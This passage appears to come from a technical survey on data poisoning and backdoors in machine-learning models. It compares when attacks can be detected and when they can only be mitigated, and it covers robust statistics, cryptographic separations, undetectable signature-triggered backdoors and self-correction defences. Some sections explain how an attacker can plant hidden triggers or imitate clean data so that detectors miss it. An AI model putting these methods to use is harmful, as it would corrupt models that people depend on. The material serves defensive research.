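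Another option is to fix the ordinary learner in advance. This is realistic if a data provider's customers all train with the same standard software and will not switch to a mitigation procedure. The fixed learner has to work well on clean data; otherwise, it is trivial that no detector exists. In classification, any mitigation procedure can be turned into a detector for the fixed learner by comparing the models the two produce. Mitigation can therefore be possible without detection only where this comparison fails, such as when inputs have many correct outputs, when the defender has no fresh inputs, or when the harm is too small or too rare to show up as disagreement between the models.

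The mitigation procedure may also run later, with resources that the ordinary learner did not have. In Gluch and Goldwasser, mitigation uses extra samples and takes place after the defender has seen the attacker's inputs. They point out that the defender could draw these samples during training and store them privately without weakening the guarantee. It therefore doesn't matter when the samples are collected, as long as the defender trains the published model without them and keeps them hidden from the attacker. Similarly, for training sets, a defender might train on downloaded data in January and receive 1,000 trusted examples in March. A procedure that needs the trusted examples can repair the model in March, but it could not have been the ordinary learner in January.

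## Why a mitigation can exist where no detector does

When an attacker makes data from one honest source look like data from another, a complete detector has to accept the altered set. This happened in the example where the attacker relabelled a tenth of the emails, and mitigation failed there too. In other cases mitigation can succeed, if a single answer is accurate enough for both sources.

### The overlap argument

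Let D₁ and D₂ be two of the distributions that the defender has to allow for. The argument has four premises:

1. With at most k changes, the attacker can turn a clean set from D₁ into one that looks like a clean set from D₂.
2. A complete detector accepts clean sets from D₂ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The detector has only the set to go on, so it accepts sets that look the same equally often.
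4. Some answer is accurate under both D₁ and D₂.

The first three imply that the detector accepts the altered set with probability at least 1 − δ, and so misses the attack. The fourth lets a mitigation procedure return the shared answer without knowing which source the data came from.

The imitation doesn't have to be perfect. If γ is the total variation distance between the altered sets and clean sets from D₂, then

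Pr[Det(S′) = reject] ≤ δ + γ

Soundness against tampering requires this probability to be at least 1 − δ, so the distance γ must be at least 1 − 2δ. If δ is 1%, detection is possible only when γ is at least 0.98. This limit holds regardless of the detector's computing power, unlike separations that rest on cryptography.

The earlier example of swapping one honest training email for another ruled out full soundness against tampering, but that swap left the distribution of the data unchanged. Here the attacker changes the distribution, and the detector still misses the change.

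### Two normal distributions

Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and an answer is good if it lies within 0.2 of the true mean. D₁ has mean 0 and D₂ has mean 0.125. Their bell curves cross at 0.0625, halfway between the means. A value falls below this point with probability 52.5% under D₁ and 47.5% under D₂, so the total variation distance is about 5%.

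The attacker reads a clean set of 10,000 values from D₁ and keeps every value above 0.0625. It keeps a value x below that point with probability exp(0.125x − 0.0078), the height of D₂'s curve at x divided by the height of D₁'s. It discards a value of −1 about 12% of the time and a value of −2 about 23% of the time. It replaces each discarded value with a random value above 0.0625, drawn with probability density proportional to the gap between the two curves. Every value in the altered set then has exactly the distribution D₂.

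This takes 498 replacements on average, with a standard deviation of 22. An attacker who can make k = 600 replacements will therefore run out in fewer than one case in 100,000. If a detector has no trusted examples and accepts 99% of clean sets from D₂, it will reject the altered sets only about 1% of the time.

The median is a good mitigation procedure here. For the median of the altered set to exceed 0.2 when the true mean is 0, at least 5,000 values must exceed 0.2. The attacker can supply 600 of these, so at least 4,400 must come from the clean set. The clean set is expected to contain 4,207 such values, with a standard deviation of 49, so 4,400 is almost four standard deviations above the expected number. The same calculation applies to a median below −0.2. The median therefore stays within 0.2 of the true mean with more than 99.9% probability, whichever 600 values the attacker changes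 and whatever it replaces them with.

But the example rules out only soundness against tampering. If the ordinary learner takes the average, it returns about 0.125 on the altered set, which is still a good answer.

Requiring a more accurate answer does not create a case where harmful poisoning is undetectable but can still be mitigated. Suppose a good answer must lie within 0.1 of the truth. The average of 0.125 is now a bad answer for D₁, whose mean is 0, yet the detector must still accept the set. The same set could also have come from a source with mean 0.25 if the attacker had shifted the values down. No answer lies within 0.1 of both 0 and 0.25, so mitigation fails too. In this family of sources, ignoring sampling error, imitation becomes harmful at the point where mitigation becomes impossible.

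The imitation also depends on the attacker's power to remove examples. If 6% of the values come from an attacker who can only add, at least 31.3% of the mixture will lie below −0.43, compared with 28.9% for D₂. In a set of 10,000, this difference is more than five standard deviations. But Diakonikolas and Kane explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) that even this weaker attacker can prevent anyone from estimating the mean with an error below the order of η, however large the set. The attacker chooses its additions so that two sources with different means produce the same mixture. The defender may then notice that the mixture isn't normal but still can't tell which source it came from.

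### Trusted examples for detection and for estimation

Suppose the defender also has m trusted values. If the attacker has imitated D₂, the trusted values come from D₁. If the suspect set is clean and comes from D₂, the trusted values also come from D₂. The suspect set has the same distribution in both cases, so the defender must decide from the trusted values alone whether they come from a distribution with mean 0 or 0.125.

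The best test compares their average with 0.0625. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√m, and to keep both kinds of error at 5% or less, the defender needs

1.645/√m ≤ 0.0625, so m ≥ (1.645/0.0625)² ≈ 693

Estimating the mean afresh takes far fewer values. For the average of the trusted values to lie within 0.2 of the truth with 95% probability, the defender needs

1.96/√m ≤ 0.2, so m ≥ (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 97

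A defender with 500 trusted values can therefore discard the suspect set and still get a good answer, but cannot reliably tell whether someone altered that set. The median of the suspect set gives a good answer without any trusted values.

The gap between the two numbers grows as the attack gets weaker. An attacker who changes about 50 values can imitate a source with mean 0.0125. Detecting this attack takes about 69,000 trusted values, nearly seven times the size of the training set. Mitigation gets easier because the attacker moves the estimate less while the permitted error stays at 0.2.

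### A task with three answers

A gap that involves harm requires a task with more than one correct answer. The two normal sources stay the same, but the possible answers are now a, b and c. The correct answers are a and c under D₁, and b and c under D₂. The answers could be phone chargers, where a fits the sockets of one country, b fits those of another, and c fits both.

The ordinary learner, which the defender has fixed in advance, returns a if the average of the training set is below 0.0625, and b otherwise. On a clean set of 10,000 values, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the learner is wrong less than once in a billion times. The attacker then makes a set drawn from D₁ look like one drawn from D₂, as before.

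| Training set | Ordinary learner's answer | Correct answers | Mitigation procedure's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, from D₁ | a | a, c | c |
| Clean, from D₂ | b | b, c | c |
| From D₁, altered to look like D₂ | b | a, c | c |

The last two sets look the same, so a complete detector has to accept both, and the defender gets a wrong answer in the last case. Therefore, no detector without trusted examples can be both complete and sound against harm in this example. The mitigation procedure always returns c, which is correct in every case.

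The ordinary learner and the mitigation procedure disagree in all three rows, so comparing their answers, as in the previous section, does not help detect poisoning. Without c, mitigation would also fail, because no remaining answer is correct for both sources.

A procedure that always returns c learns nothing from the data, but a slightly larger task makes learning necessary. Suppose the sources come in pairs, with means of 0 and 0.125, 10 and 10.125, 20 and 20.125, and so on, and each pair has its own three answers. The mitigation procedure now has to use the data to find the right pair. It can do this reliably by taking the median, although nobody can tell which member of the pair the data came from.

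The gap disappears if the defender can check answers, since trying charger b once in a real socket shows that it doesn't fit. It also disappears if the defender has enough trusted values to tell the sources apart, or can switch to a learner that returns c, because accepting every set is then sound against harm. The example therefore proves only that a gap is possible for defenders who are committed to a particular learner and cannot easily check its output.

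### The filter algorithm

When each training example is a single number, the median is easy to compute, but examples usually consist of many numbers. Suppose each example has 10,000 coordinates with independent normal noise of variance 1. A typical clean example lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples can put them all at distance 100 in the same direction. This moves the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1, even though none of these examples is unusually far from the mean.

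According to Diakonikolas and Kane, most natural ways to extend the median to many coordinates, such as taking the median of each coordinate separately, also have an error that grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Tukey's median, which depends on the data in every direction at once, avoids this growth, but computing it is NP-hard in general, so a fast method is unlikely to exist.

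*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced the filter algorithm, one of the first efficient algorithms whose error did not grow with the number of coordinates. It works because the defender does not have to find every bad example. If the attacker's examples lie at distance 100 in random directions, it may be impossible to tell them from clean ones, but their effects on the average mostly cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane write that an algorithm only has to detect the "consequential outliers", the ones that can move the estimate significantly.

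Bad examples can move the average only if they are shifted, on average, in one direction, and this raises the variance in that direction. If a fraction η of the examples moves the average by Δ, those examples must lie an average of Δ/η from the true mean in that direction, so they add at least η·(Δ/η)² = Δ²/η to the variance. With η at 1%, a shift of 1 adds at least 100 to a variance that should be 1, and a shift of 0.1 adds at least 1. A shift of 0.01 may add only 0.01, which is hard to notice, but a shift that small does little damage.

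This is why the filter from the previous section keeps removing examples that lie far out in the direction of greatest variance. It stops and returns the average of the remaining examples once no direction has a variance much above 1.

In one version, the algorithm takes the ηn furthest examples in each round and scores each by its squared distance from the average along that direction. It removes each one with a probability proportional to its score and always removes the furthest one, so there are at most n rounds. When the variance is too high, at least half of the total score belongs to bad examples, so each round removes, on average, at least as many bad examples as good ones. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, with probability at least 2/3, the algorithm removes at most on the order of ηn good examples in total.

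The accuracy guarantee comes from the stopping rule. Let s be the furthest that the average of the clean set can end up from the true mean if someone deletes any fraction η of its examples. If the variance of the remaining examples is at most 1 + λ in every direction, their average differs from the true mean by at most the order of

s + √(ηλ)

For normally distributed data and a large enough set, s is of order η·√log(1/η). If the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1, s is of order √η. The proof does not assume that the remaining examples are all clean.

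In the imitation of D₂, the altered set has a variance of about 1, so the filter stops at the first check, returns an average of about 0.125 and leaves roughly 500 replaced values in the set. If the attacker instead replaces 600 random values with the number 10, the average moves to 0.6 and the variance rises to 6.6, so the filter starts removing values.

A high variance is therefore good evidence of bad data if the defender's assumption about clean data is right. A normal variance is evidence that the average is accurate, but the set may still contain bad data. Up to a third of the examples removed in a round of the basic version can be good, so removal does not reliably show that an example is bad.

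*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) adapts this method to problems in which only a few coordinates matter. Its filter quickly finds suspicious directions without computing the full covariance matrix.

Bahng and Zhang describe spectral signatures, a method that applies a similar check to a neural network's internal representations of the training examples. Poisoned examples often cluster in a distinct direction in these representations. An attacker can defeat the method by making the network learn representations that no longer separate poisoned examples from clean ones. The guarantee for means does not apply here because it depends on knowing how clean data behave.

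### Controlling a machine from a poisoned record

The overlap argument also applies to control engineering. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, by Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, considers an operator who does not know the equations that govern a machine and plans its inputs from a stored record of past inputs and sensor readings. Protected storage holds the inputs and some of the readings, but the attacker can rewrite the other readings without limit.

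The proof that detection is impossible constructs two machines that can produce the same record. The first has a protected position sensor and an unprotected speed sensor. The second is identical, except that its speed sensor reports the speed plus the position. If the attacker subtracts the position readings from the second machine's speed readings, the poisoned record is identical to an unpoisoned record of the first machine, so any detector that works from the record alone must treat the two cases the same way.

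An attacker can evade detection by altering one sensor's readings, even if the operator knows that an attacker would alter only one. The operator could check whether the sensors agree with each other if they knew the equations relating the readings, but here they don't.

Every machine that fits the protected readings also fits the full record, because some attack would explain any mismatch with the unprotected readings. The unprotected readings are therefore useless for any worst-case guarantee, and the best worst-case design ignores them. This is much worse than in the normal example, where the suspect values remain useful because the attacker can change only 6% of them.

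The paper's controller, Secure DeePC, builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which predicts the machine's behaviour directly from recorded data. It works in two phases. In the first, it uses only the protected readings and adds a small random signal to its inputs while it collects new measurements, which the paper assumes are free of attacks.

Once the inputs have varied enough, the controller can determine how the unprotected readings depend on recent inputs and protected readings. It uses this relationship to reconstruct the original record, except for the first few time steps. The second phase uses the reconstructed record and performs as well as a standard controller that is given the machine's equations.

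This guarantee requires a linear machine without noise, protected readings that determine its internal state, and old inputs that varied enough. The controller must also be able to find inputs that satisfy all the limits from the switch onwards. With noise, exact reconstruction is generally impossible, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

Shinohara and colleagues tested the controller in simulations of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. They protected the readings of position and angle, and the attacker subtracted the position from the speed, as in the proof. In 20 trials with different starting positions, ordinary DeePC lost control every time. A controller that used only the protected readings followed its target well but broke the speed limit. Secure DeePC broke the limit slightly at first and then obeyed every limit.

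In the first phase, the operator mitigates the attack without a detector by relying on trusted data, but cannot guarantee that the speed stays within its limit. In the second phase, the controller can also detect the attack by comparing the stored readings with the reconstructed ones. The impossibility proof still holds, because it applies only to the old record and this comparison also uses the new measurements.

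### Is effective poisoning always detectable?

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that effective trigger attacks are detectable, which appears to contradict the results above. Whether their theorem conflicts with the overlap argument depends on how they define "effective" and on what information the detector has.

Their Conformal Separability Test uses a test input to compare two labelled collections. For each possible label, it calculates a p-value for each collection, which is the share of examples in that collection that look at least as odd as the input with that label. The test takes the smaller p-value for each label, then the largest of these across all labels. If the result is below a threshold, no label makes the input look normal beside both collections, and the test flags the input.

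Suppose a stop sign carries the attacker's trigger. Measured against the clean collection, the label "stop" has a p-value of 0.6 and "speed limit" has 0.01. Measured against the poisoned collection, "stop" has 0.01 and "speed limit" has 0.7. Each label's smaller p-value is 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the test flags the sign.

An attack counts as effective at a given threshold if an input with the trigger meets two conditions. When the input is compared with the clean collection, the attacker's label must have a p-value below both the threshold and the correct label's p-value. When the input is compared with the poisoned collection, the attacker's label must be the only one with a p-value above the threshold. No label can then be above the threshold for both collections, so the test flags the input. Most of the result therefore follows directly from the definition, which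 uses the same measure of oddness as the test. The rest of the proof shows that the test would rarely flag an input if both collections were clean.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of labels. To use the test, the defender needs data known to be clean and some inputs that carry the trigger. In the experiments, each test used 500 unseen images with the trigger and 500 without it.

The test worked well against strong attacks. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it missed at most 1.4% of the images with the trigger and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. It also worked against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image by slightly changing others. It missed 9% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones, although the attack succeeded only 35% of the time.

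The test was much less reliable at very low poisoning rates, even when the attack often worked. On the GTSRB traffic signs, poisoning 0.01% of the images gave the attacker an 88% success rate, and the test missed between 27% and 44% of the images with the trigger, depending on the threshold. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.002% of the images gave a 69% success rate, and the test missed almost half of those with the trigger. These misses are consistent with the theorem, because an attack can change the model's answer without being "effective" in the paper's sense, which is narrower than a defender might expect.

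The theorem is consistent with the overlap argument because the theorem's detector has a clean collection to compare with the suspect data. In the three-answer task, a detector with enough trusted values could also catch the harmful imitation. The impossibility results apply to defenders who have only the suspect data or too few trusted examples. Unlike the theorem, they also cover harmless alterations, such as the imitation of D₂ when the permitted error is 0.2.

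The clean collection in the experiments was the full original training set. A defender who has that set can train on it and ignore the suspect one. The test is therefore most useful for checking whether a later copy of the data has changed, which is the use Esfandiari and colleagues have in mind.

Kaneko is similarly optimistic about backdoors introduced through poisoned labels, concluding that an attacker cannot cryptographically hide them from a defender who can inspect the model and has representative labelled observations of the trigger condition. This result also assumes the defender has information that the suspect set alone may not provide.

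Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show why some such information is necessary. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone added a hat. Without further knowledge, a detector can't distinguish this attack from an unaltered collection in which many cats wear hats.

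Some triggers work even if nobody has tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball" because of what the original training images contain. An attacker could use the ball as a trigger, even though comparing the training set with a clean copy would show no difference.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against backdoors must assume something about the data or the attack. Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, the one for which an extra example changes the model most. Mitigation needs assumptions too. Partition and vote works well only if the features needed for accurate answers appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many real data sets, where important features can be rare.

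Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data detection requires in general, and they ask whether some attacks are impossible to detect without any. The two normal sources give one such case, although it is not one of the trigger attacks they study. In that case, detection requires four times as many trusted values each time the attacker halves the shift.

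## Cryptographic results on detection and mitigation

So far, attacks have escaped detection because the altered training set had nearly the same distribution as an honest one, so unlimited computing power did not help the detector. If all parties have limited computing power, an attack can also escape detection when the two distributions are very different, as long as no efficient algorithm can distinguish them.

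Suppose each training email includes an encrypted copy of its correct label, and the defender has neither the key nor any trusted examples. The attacker relabels every email scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 as harmless but leaves the encrypted copies alone. A detector with unlimited computing power could decrypt the copies and reject every altered set because they contradict the visible labels. If the encryption is secure, an efficient detector can't distinguish the altered set from an honest one with a cut-off of 0.6, because doing so would reveal information about the encrypted labels.

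The overlap argument still works here with one change. Let ν be the largest advantage that any efficient algorithm has in telling the altered sets from clean sets with a cut-off of 0.6. For an efficient and complete detector,

Pr[Det(S′) = reject] ≤ δ + ν

Secure encryption makes ν negligible, and ν stays negligible even if the set becomes a thousand times larger. In the two-coin example, by contrast, more tosses made the coins easier to tell apart. Limits on computing power also restrict the attacker, who cannot, for example, forge a digital signature. The results of Gluch and Goldwasser depend on both effects.

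### Why the two defences are equivalent for classification

In Gluch and Goldwasser's three-round game, the attacker sends inputs to a trained model. Their first theorem proves that, in this game, a classification task has a defence by detection if and only if it has a defence by mitigation.

Detection implies mitigation almost immediately, because the definition of mitigation used here allows an alarm. A defender with a detector can return the published model's answers together with the detector's verdict. If the detector raises no alarm, most of the answers are correct, which is all that mitigation requires. This works for every task, but it does not improve the answers.

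The other direction takes the comparison from the section on turning one defence into the other and applies it to the attacker's own inputs. The detector raises an alarm when the mitigation procedure does, or when the procedure's answers differ from the published model's on too many inputs in the batch.

Unlike Tramèr's slow search, the comparison needs roughly as much time and as many examples as the defence it starts from. It also works no matter how far the attacker's inputs are from honest ones.

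### A generative task that allows only mitigation

The second theorem concerns generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a task in which a defender can mitigate attacks but not detect them.

Each input in this task has a whole-number level. A valid answer to an input at level ℓ is another input at level ℓ + √ℓ or above. For example, a question at level 100 needs an answer at level 110 or above. Half of honest inputs are at level 1, a quarter are at level 2, and only about one in a million is above level 20. Half of all inputs are readable, and the other half are encrypted, which hides their level.

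Each example drawn from the distribution contains a digital signature, and an input at level ℓ contains a proof that whoever made it knew ℓ different signatures. Because nobody can fake a level, producing high-level inputs takes many examples.

Suppose the defender trains on K = 1,000,000 examples. In Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss's proof (October 2026 version), the defender keeps 250,000 signatures and builds a model containing 500 proofs, at levels 500, 1,000 and so on up to 250,000. The model answers each question with the lowest-level proof that is high enough, so it almost never fails on honest inputs.

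The attacker can find a question that defeats this model by feeding it its own answers. The first question is at level 1 and its answer is at level 500. The attacker submits each answer as the next question. After 500 correct answers, the attacker has a valid question at level 250,000. A valid answer would have to be a proof at level 250,500 or above, and the model has none.

Some version of this attack works against any model that the defender publishes in advance. Against an arbitrary model, the attacker in the proof has up to 10√K rounds, or 10,000 in this example. If the model answered correctly in every round, the level would pass four million. But training and the attack together use at most two million examples, too few to reach that level, so the model must fail in some round.

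Mitigation works because the defender can draw fresh examples after the question arrives. With K = 1,000,000 training examples, the defender draws 4√K = 4,000 fresh ones, takes 500 new signatures from them and combines these with the 250,000 from training. This gives a proof at level 250,500, which answers every question up to level 250,000. An attacker who draws at most 250,000 examples cannot construct a question above that level. Mitigation uses 0.4% as many examples as training, and this percentage falls as K grows.

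Putting the extra proof into the published model would not help, because the attacker would then reach level 250,500 and ask a question from there. The limit on the attacker also matters, because an attacker with 600,000 examples would have about 300,000 readable signatures, enough to construct a question that the defender could not answer.

Detection fails because the attacker can encrypt the difficult question. A readable question at level 250,000 would be conspicuous, but an encrypted one looks like any other encrypted input. The attacker sends an encrypted question half the time and an ordinary readable input the other half, the same mixture as in honest inputs. The model in the example gets about half of the attacker's inputs wrong, and any published model provably gets at least about a quarter wrong. An efficient detector flags these inputs hardly more often than honest ones.

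Comparing the published model's answer with the mitigation procedure's does not help, since two valid answers can be at different levels. Without decrypting anything, the defender could compute whether the published answer's level is high enough, but the result would also be encrypted, and the defender does not have the key.

### What each cryptographic assumption contributes

The construction assumes that three cryptographic tools exist. One is a strongly unforgeable signature scheme, which ensures that reaching a higher level requires more examples. Someone who has seen many signatures on a message cannot produce a new one, even on that message, so the only way to get more signatures is to draw more examples.

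The second tool is a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge (zk-SNARK), a short proof that someone knows certain information, which anyone can check without learning the information itself. If the proofs in the published model revealed the defender's 250,000 signatures, the attacker could add its own and construct a question too hard for the defender to answer. The proofs must also be short because otherwise the length of an encrypted input could reveal its level.

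The third tool is identity-based fully homomorphic encryption. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, so both the published model and the mitigation procedure can answer questions that they cannot decrypt. In an identity-based scheme, each identity, here a random string, has its own decryption key.

The attacker needs some of these keys to test the model, so each encrypted example comes with a key for a different, unrelated identity. The attacker collects these keys and encrypts test questions under the matching identities, so it can read the model's answers and see where the model first fails. If the examples didn't include these keys, a defender might publish a model that handles encrypted questions better than readable ones, and the attacker couldn't find its limit.

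Signatures need only one-way functions, but the other two tools need stronger assumptions. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss state that they did not try to minimise these assumptions. The theorem shows that such a task can exist, but gives no evidence that ordinary text generation has this structure.

### What the October 2026 version claims

The October 2026 version has a new title, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a third author and different definitions. Before the attacker acts, an adversarial defence publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs. An active adversarial defence can also compute new answers after it receives the input. These two kinds of defence roughly correspond to detection and mitigation in the 2025 version.

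The new definition also changes the conditions on detection. For each attacker, the published model must answer most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule must flag them at a different rate from honest inputs. The definition does not limit the false-alarm rate, and it fixes the flagging rule in advance. In the 2025 theorem, the detector could draw many more examples after seeing the inputs and still failed. The attack succeeds with a constant number of examples in the 2025 theorem and with order √K examples, up to logarithmic factors, in the 2026 proof.

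In the new version, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct two generative tasks where an active defence succeeds but every defence fixed in advance fails. The first is the signature task. In the second, levels measure sequential computing steps instead of examples, so reaching a high level takes a long time even on many processors. If training has a computing budget of S, answering the attacker's question takes somewhat more than √S. The defender continues the computation from the point the question has reached.

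Computing later gives no such advantage in classification. If an active defence works for a classification task, the defender can build a fixed rule that compares the defence's answers with the published model's, so the earlier equivalence still holds in this form.

The new version gives a conditional answer to the title's question for classification. A transferable attack generates inputs that fool every defender within a given computing budget and that none of these defenders can tell from honest inputs. The new version proves that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or an adversarial defence, provided that the successful side has roughly the square of the other side's budget. If the weaker side can use a million operations, the stronger side needs on the order of a trillion, ignoring logarithmic factors.

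The proof models attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender scores for answering correctly and for telling the attacker's inputs from honest ones. One side must have a good strategy that mixes several small algorithms, and it needs the larger budget to run the whole mixture. The defender's winning strategy again relies on comparing answers, so the proof needs each input to have a single correct label.

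The guarantees can be weak. If the learner's error is 1%, the theorem guarantees either an attack that makes every weaker defender wrong on at least 10% of the attacker's inputs, or a defence. With the defence, either the published model errs on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the flagging rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. A difference that small is of little use to a defender who needs a reliable alarm.

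Simple encryption is enough to create a transferable attack. Suppose each honest input contains a public key, a bit and an encrypted copy of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A learner can label every honest input correctly by reading the visible bit. The attacker chooses the visible bit at random, independently of the encrypted one. An efficient defender can then guess the label only about half the time and cannot tell the attacker's inputs from honest ones, so mitigation and detection both fail, as the equivalence requires.

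The spam filter is on the other side of the dichotomy. A defender who keeps the training emails private can flag any new email that would get different labels from two cut-offs that both fit those emails. With 90 clean training emails, this flags about 2.2% of honest emails on average. Every other email gets the correct label, so the defence works even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

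Experiments on reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before answering) give some support to the idea of computing later. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and other researchers, which found that giving such models more time to compute made them more robust against many kinds of attack. They also cite work that found that the benefit can reverse if the attacker sees the model's reasoning, and that it appears mainly when training already covered similar attacks. The theorems do not directly explain these experiments, because the later computation in the constructed tasks doesn't use the published model at all.

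### Which steps carry over to training sets

Both versions assume that the defender trains honestly on honest examples and that the attacker acts only at prediction time, so the theorems do not apply directly to poisoned training sets, though some steps in their proofs do.

For classification, the comparison carries over if the defender has fresh honest inputs, as shown earlier. The other half of the equivalence does not carry over, because the definitions used here require a mitigation procedure for training sets to always return an accurate model, and returning the old model with an alarm does not meet that requirement.

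The generative construction does not directly apply to training-set poisoning. Its attacker repeatedly queries a finished model to find a question that the model cannot answer, while a poisoning attacker has to act before the model exists. Harm in the poisoning setting is also measured by error on fresh examples from D. The published model has negligible error on these examples because honest questions almost never reach high levels, so it would count as a good model. The mitigation procedure in the game also receives the attacker's question before answering, while a procedure for training sets has to return a model before any question arrives.

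Two features of the cryptographic results do apply to training sets. The active defence in the October 2026 proof never raises an alarm, so in that respect it satisfies the stricter form of mitigation. Encryption can also be used to hide a difference in this setting, as a variant of the three-answer task shows.

Suppose each training example consists of a visible bit and an encrypted copy of it. Every bit is 0 in data from D₁ and 1 in data from D₂. The ordinary learner reads the visible bits and returns a for 0 or b for 1. If an attacker who can change only the visible bits turns every 0 into 1, the learner returns b, which is wrong for D₁. No efficient detector without trusted examples can be both complete and sound against harm, although a detector with unlimited computing power could decrypt one example and find that the two bits differ. A learner that always returns c avoids the harm,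 because c is correct for both D₁ and D₂.

This toy example shows that encryption can separate efficient mitigation from efficient detection for training sets too. But it has the same limits as the original three-answer task, and its attacker changes every training example.

### Undetectable backdoors in finished models

Researchers have also studied the case where the attacker trains the model. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying the model. According to Gluch and Goldwasser, a trainer can do this for any neural network if one-way functions exist.

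The trainer adds a procedure to the model that checks each input for a valid digital signature. If the input contains one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model. The attacker can slightly alter any input to include a signature. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so a hold-out test will not find the backdoor. This guarantee covers only testers who query the model, and someone who can read its code might notice the signature check.

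### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, shows that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without finding it. They compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The method builds on older work on programs that correct their own errors.

The idea is easiest to see when inputs are strings of bits and the correct label is a linear function of them. Linear here means that some fixed set of positions determines the label, which is 0 if those positions contain an even number of ones and 1 if they contain an odd number. Adding two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, then adds their labels in the same way:

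c(x + r) = c(x) + c(r)

For example, suppose the first and third bits determine the label. The string x = 1011 has label 0 and r = 0110 has label 1. Their sum is 1101, which has label 1, as the formula requires.

Suppose a suspect model f gives the wrong label on 5% of all strings, and the attacker has chosen which ones. To label a string x, the defender picks a random string r, queries the model at x + r and at r, and adds the two answers. If both answers are correct, the errors cannot affect the result:

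f(x + r) + f(r) = c(x + r) + c(r) = c(x)

The string r is random, and so is x + r, even if the attacker chose x. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability 5%, so both are right, and the trial gives the correct label, at least 90% of the time. If the defender repeats this 15 times with independent choices of r and takes the majority, the result is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. This takes 30 queries for strings of any length, while learning the rule from scratch would take about as many labelled examples as there are bits.

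The backdoor no longer works because the attacker can choose x but not r, and the defender queries the model at x only by chance. The defender cannot tell from the individual votes whether anyone planted a backdoor, because an honest model with a 5% error rate can produce the same pattern of disagreement. The defender could find a mistake on this input by comparing the corrected label with f(x), but that would not prove there is a backdoor, since honest models also make mistakes.

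The method requires the true labels to be linear, because otherwise the answers at x + r and r would not determine the label of x. Honest inputs must be uniformly distributed over all strings, so that an error rate of 5% on honest inputs also applies to x + r. The model's error must be below 25%, since otherwise the bound for a single trial is no better than a coin toss. If the true labels are only close to linear, the method returns the label given by the nearby linear rule, which is wrong for inputs where the true labels differ from that rule.

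The spam filter's cut-off does not have the first property. If a model is wrong only on emails that score between 0.50 and 0.52, its answers at other scores are consistent with any cut-off in that band, so they cannot be used to correct the mistake.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish assumptions about the true labels, which the defender usually has to take on trust, from the requirement that the model be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of trusted examples. They need no other assumption about the model, so it does not matter whether its faults came from a malicious trainer or from poisoned data.

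A defender can train a model on a training set that may be poisoned, use the hold-out test to reject the model if its average error is too high, and otherwise apply self-correction. If the labels have the right structure, self-correction can repair the backdoors and targeted mistakes that the hold-out test misses.

For inputs made of real numbers, the simple sum fails because x − r may lie outside the region where honest inputs occur. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x so that each point alone looks like a random honest input. They extrapolate linearly from the model's answers at these points to estimate the answer at x, then repeat this and take the median of the estimates.

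The extension magnifies small errors in proportion to the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 on most inputs to guarantee a corrected answer within 1 of the reference answer. The attacker can still control the corrected answer within that margin of 1. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved version magnifies errors less and prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer in either direction.

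Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method that returns a complete clean model. It covers rules, including shallow decision trees, that are weighted sums of a limited number of linear bit functions. The defender uses the suspect model to find which functions matter, discards its weights and estimates new ones from trusted examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the attacker cannot influence which functions the defender finds, so the clean model is essentially the same with or without a backdoor.

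### A limit on backdoors installed through poisoned labels

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko proves a limit on an attacker's ability to install undetectable backdoors, like those in the 2022 result, by poisoning data. Kaneko's result concerns the trigger rule V, which determines the inputs that activate the backdoor. The attacker wants a rule that ordinary training can install but that no defender can learn.

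Kaneko shows that these two aims conflict, because installing a rule through labels amounts to learning it. Suppose training on 500 examples labelled according to V produces a model that responds correctly to triggers and behaves normally otherwise. A defender with 500 similar labelled examples can run the same training and get a working version of V. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, efficient training cannot install it through labels.

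Therefore, if V is efficiently learnable, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. If V is not efficiently learnable, poisoning cannot install it. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it appears in the model's input, and the same argument applies if it affects the model only through labels.

The proof makes strong assumptions about both sides:

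- Information about V reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The inputs come from the same distribution on which the attacker later tests the backdoor.
- The training procedure is public and efficient, and its design and random choices do not depend on V.
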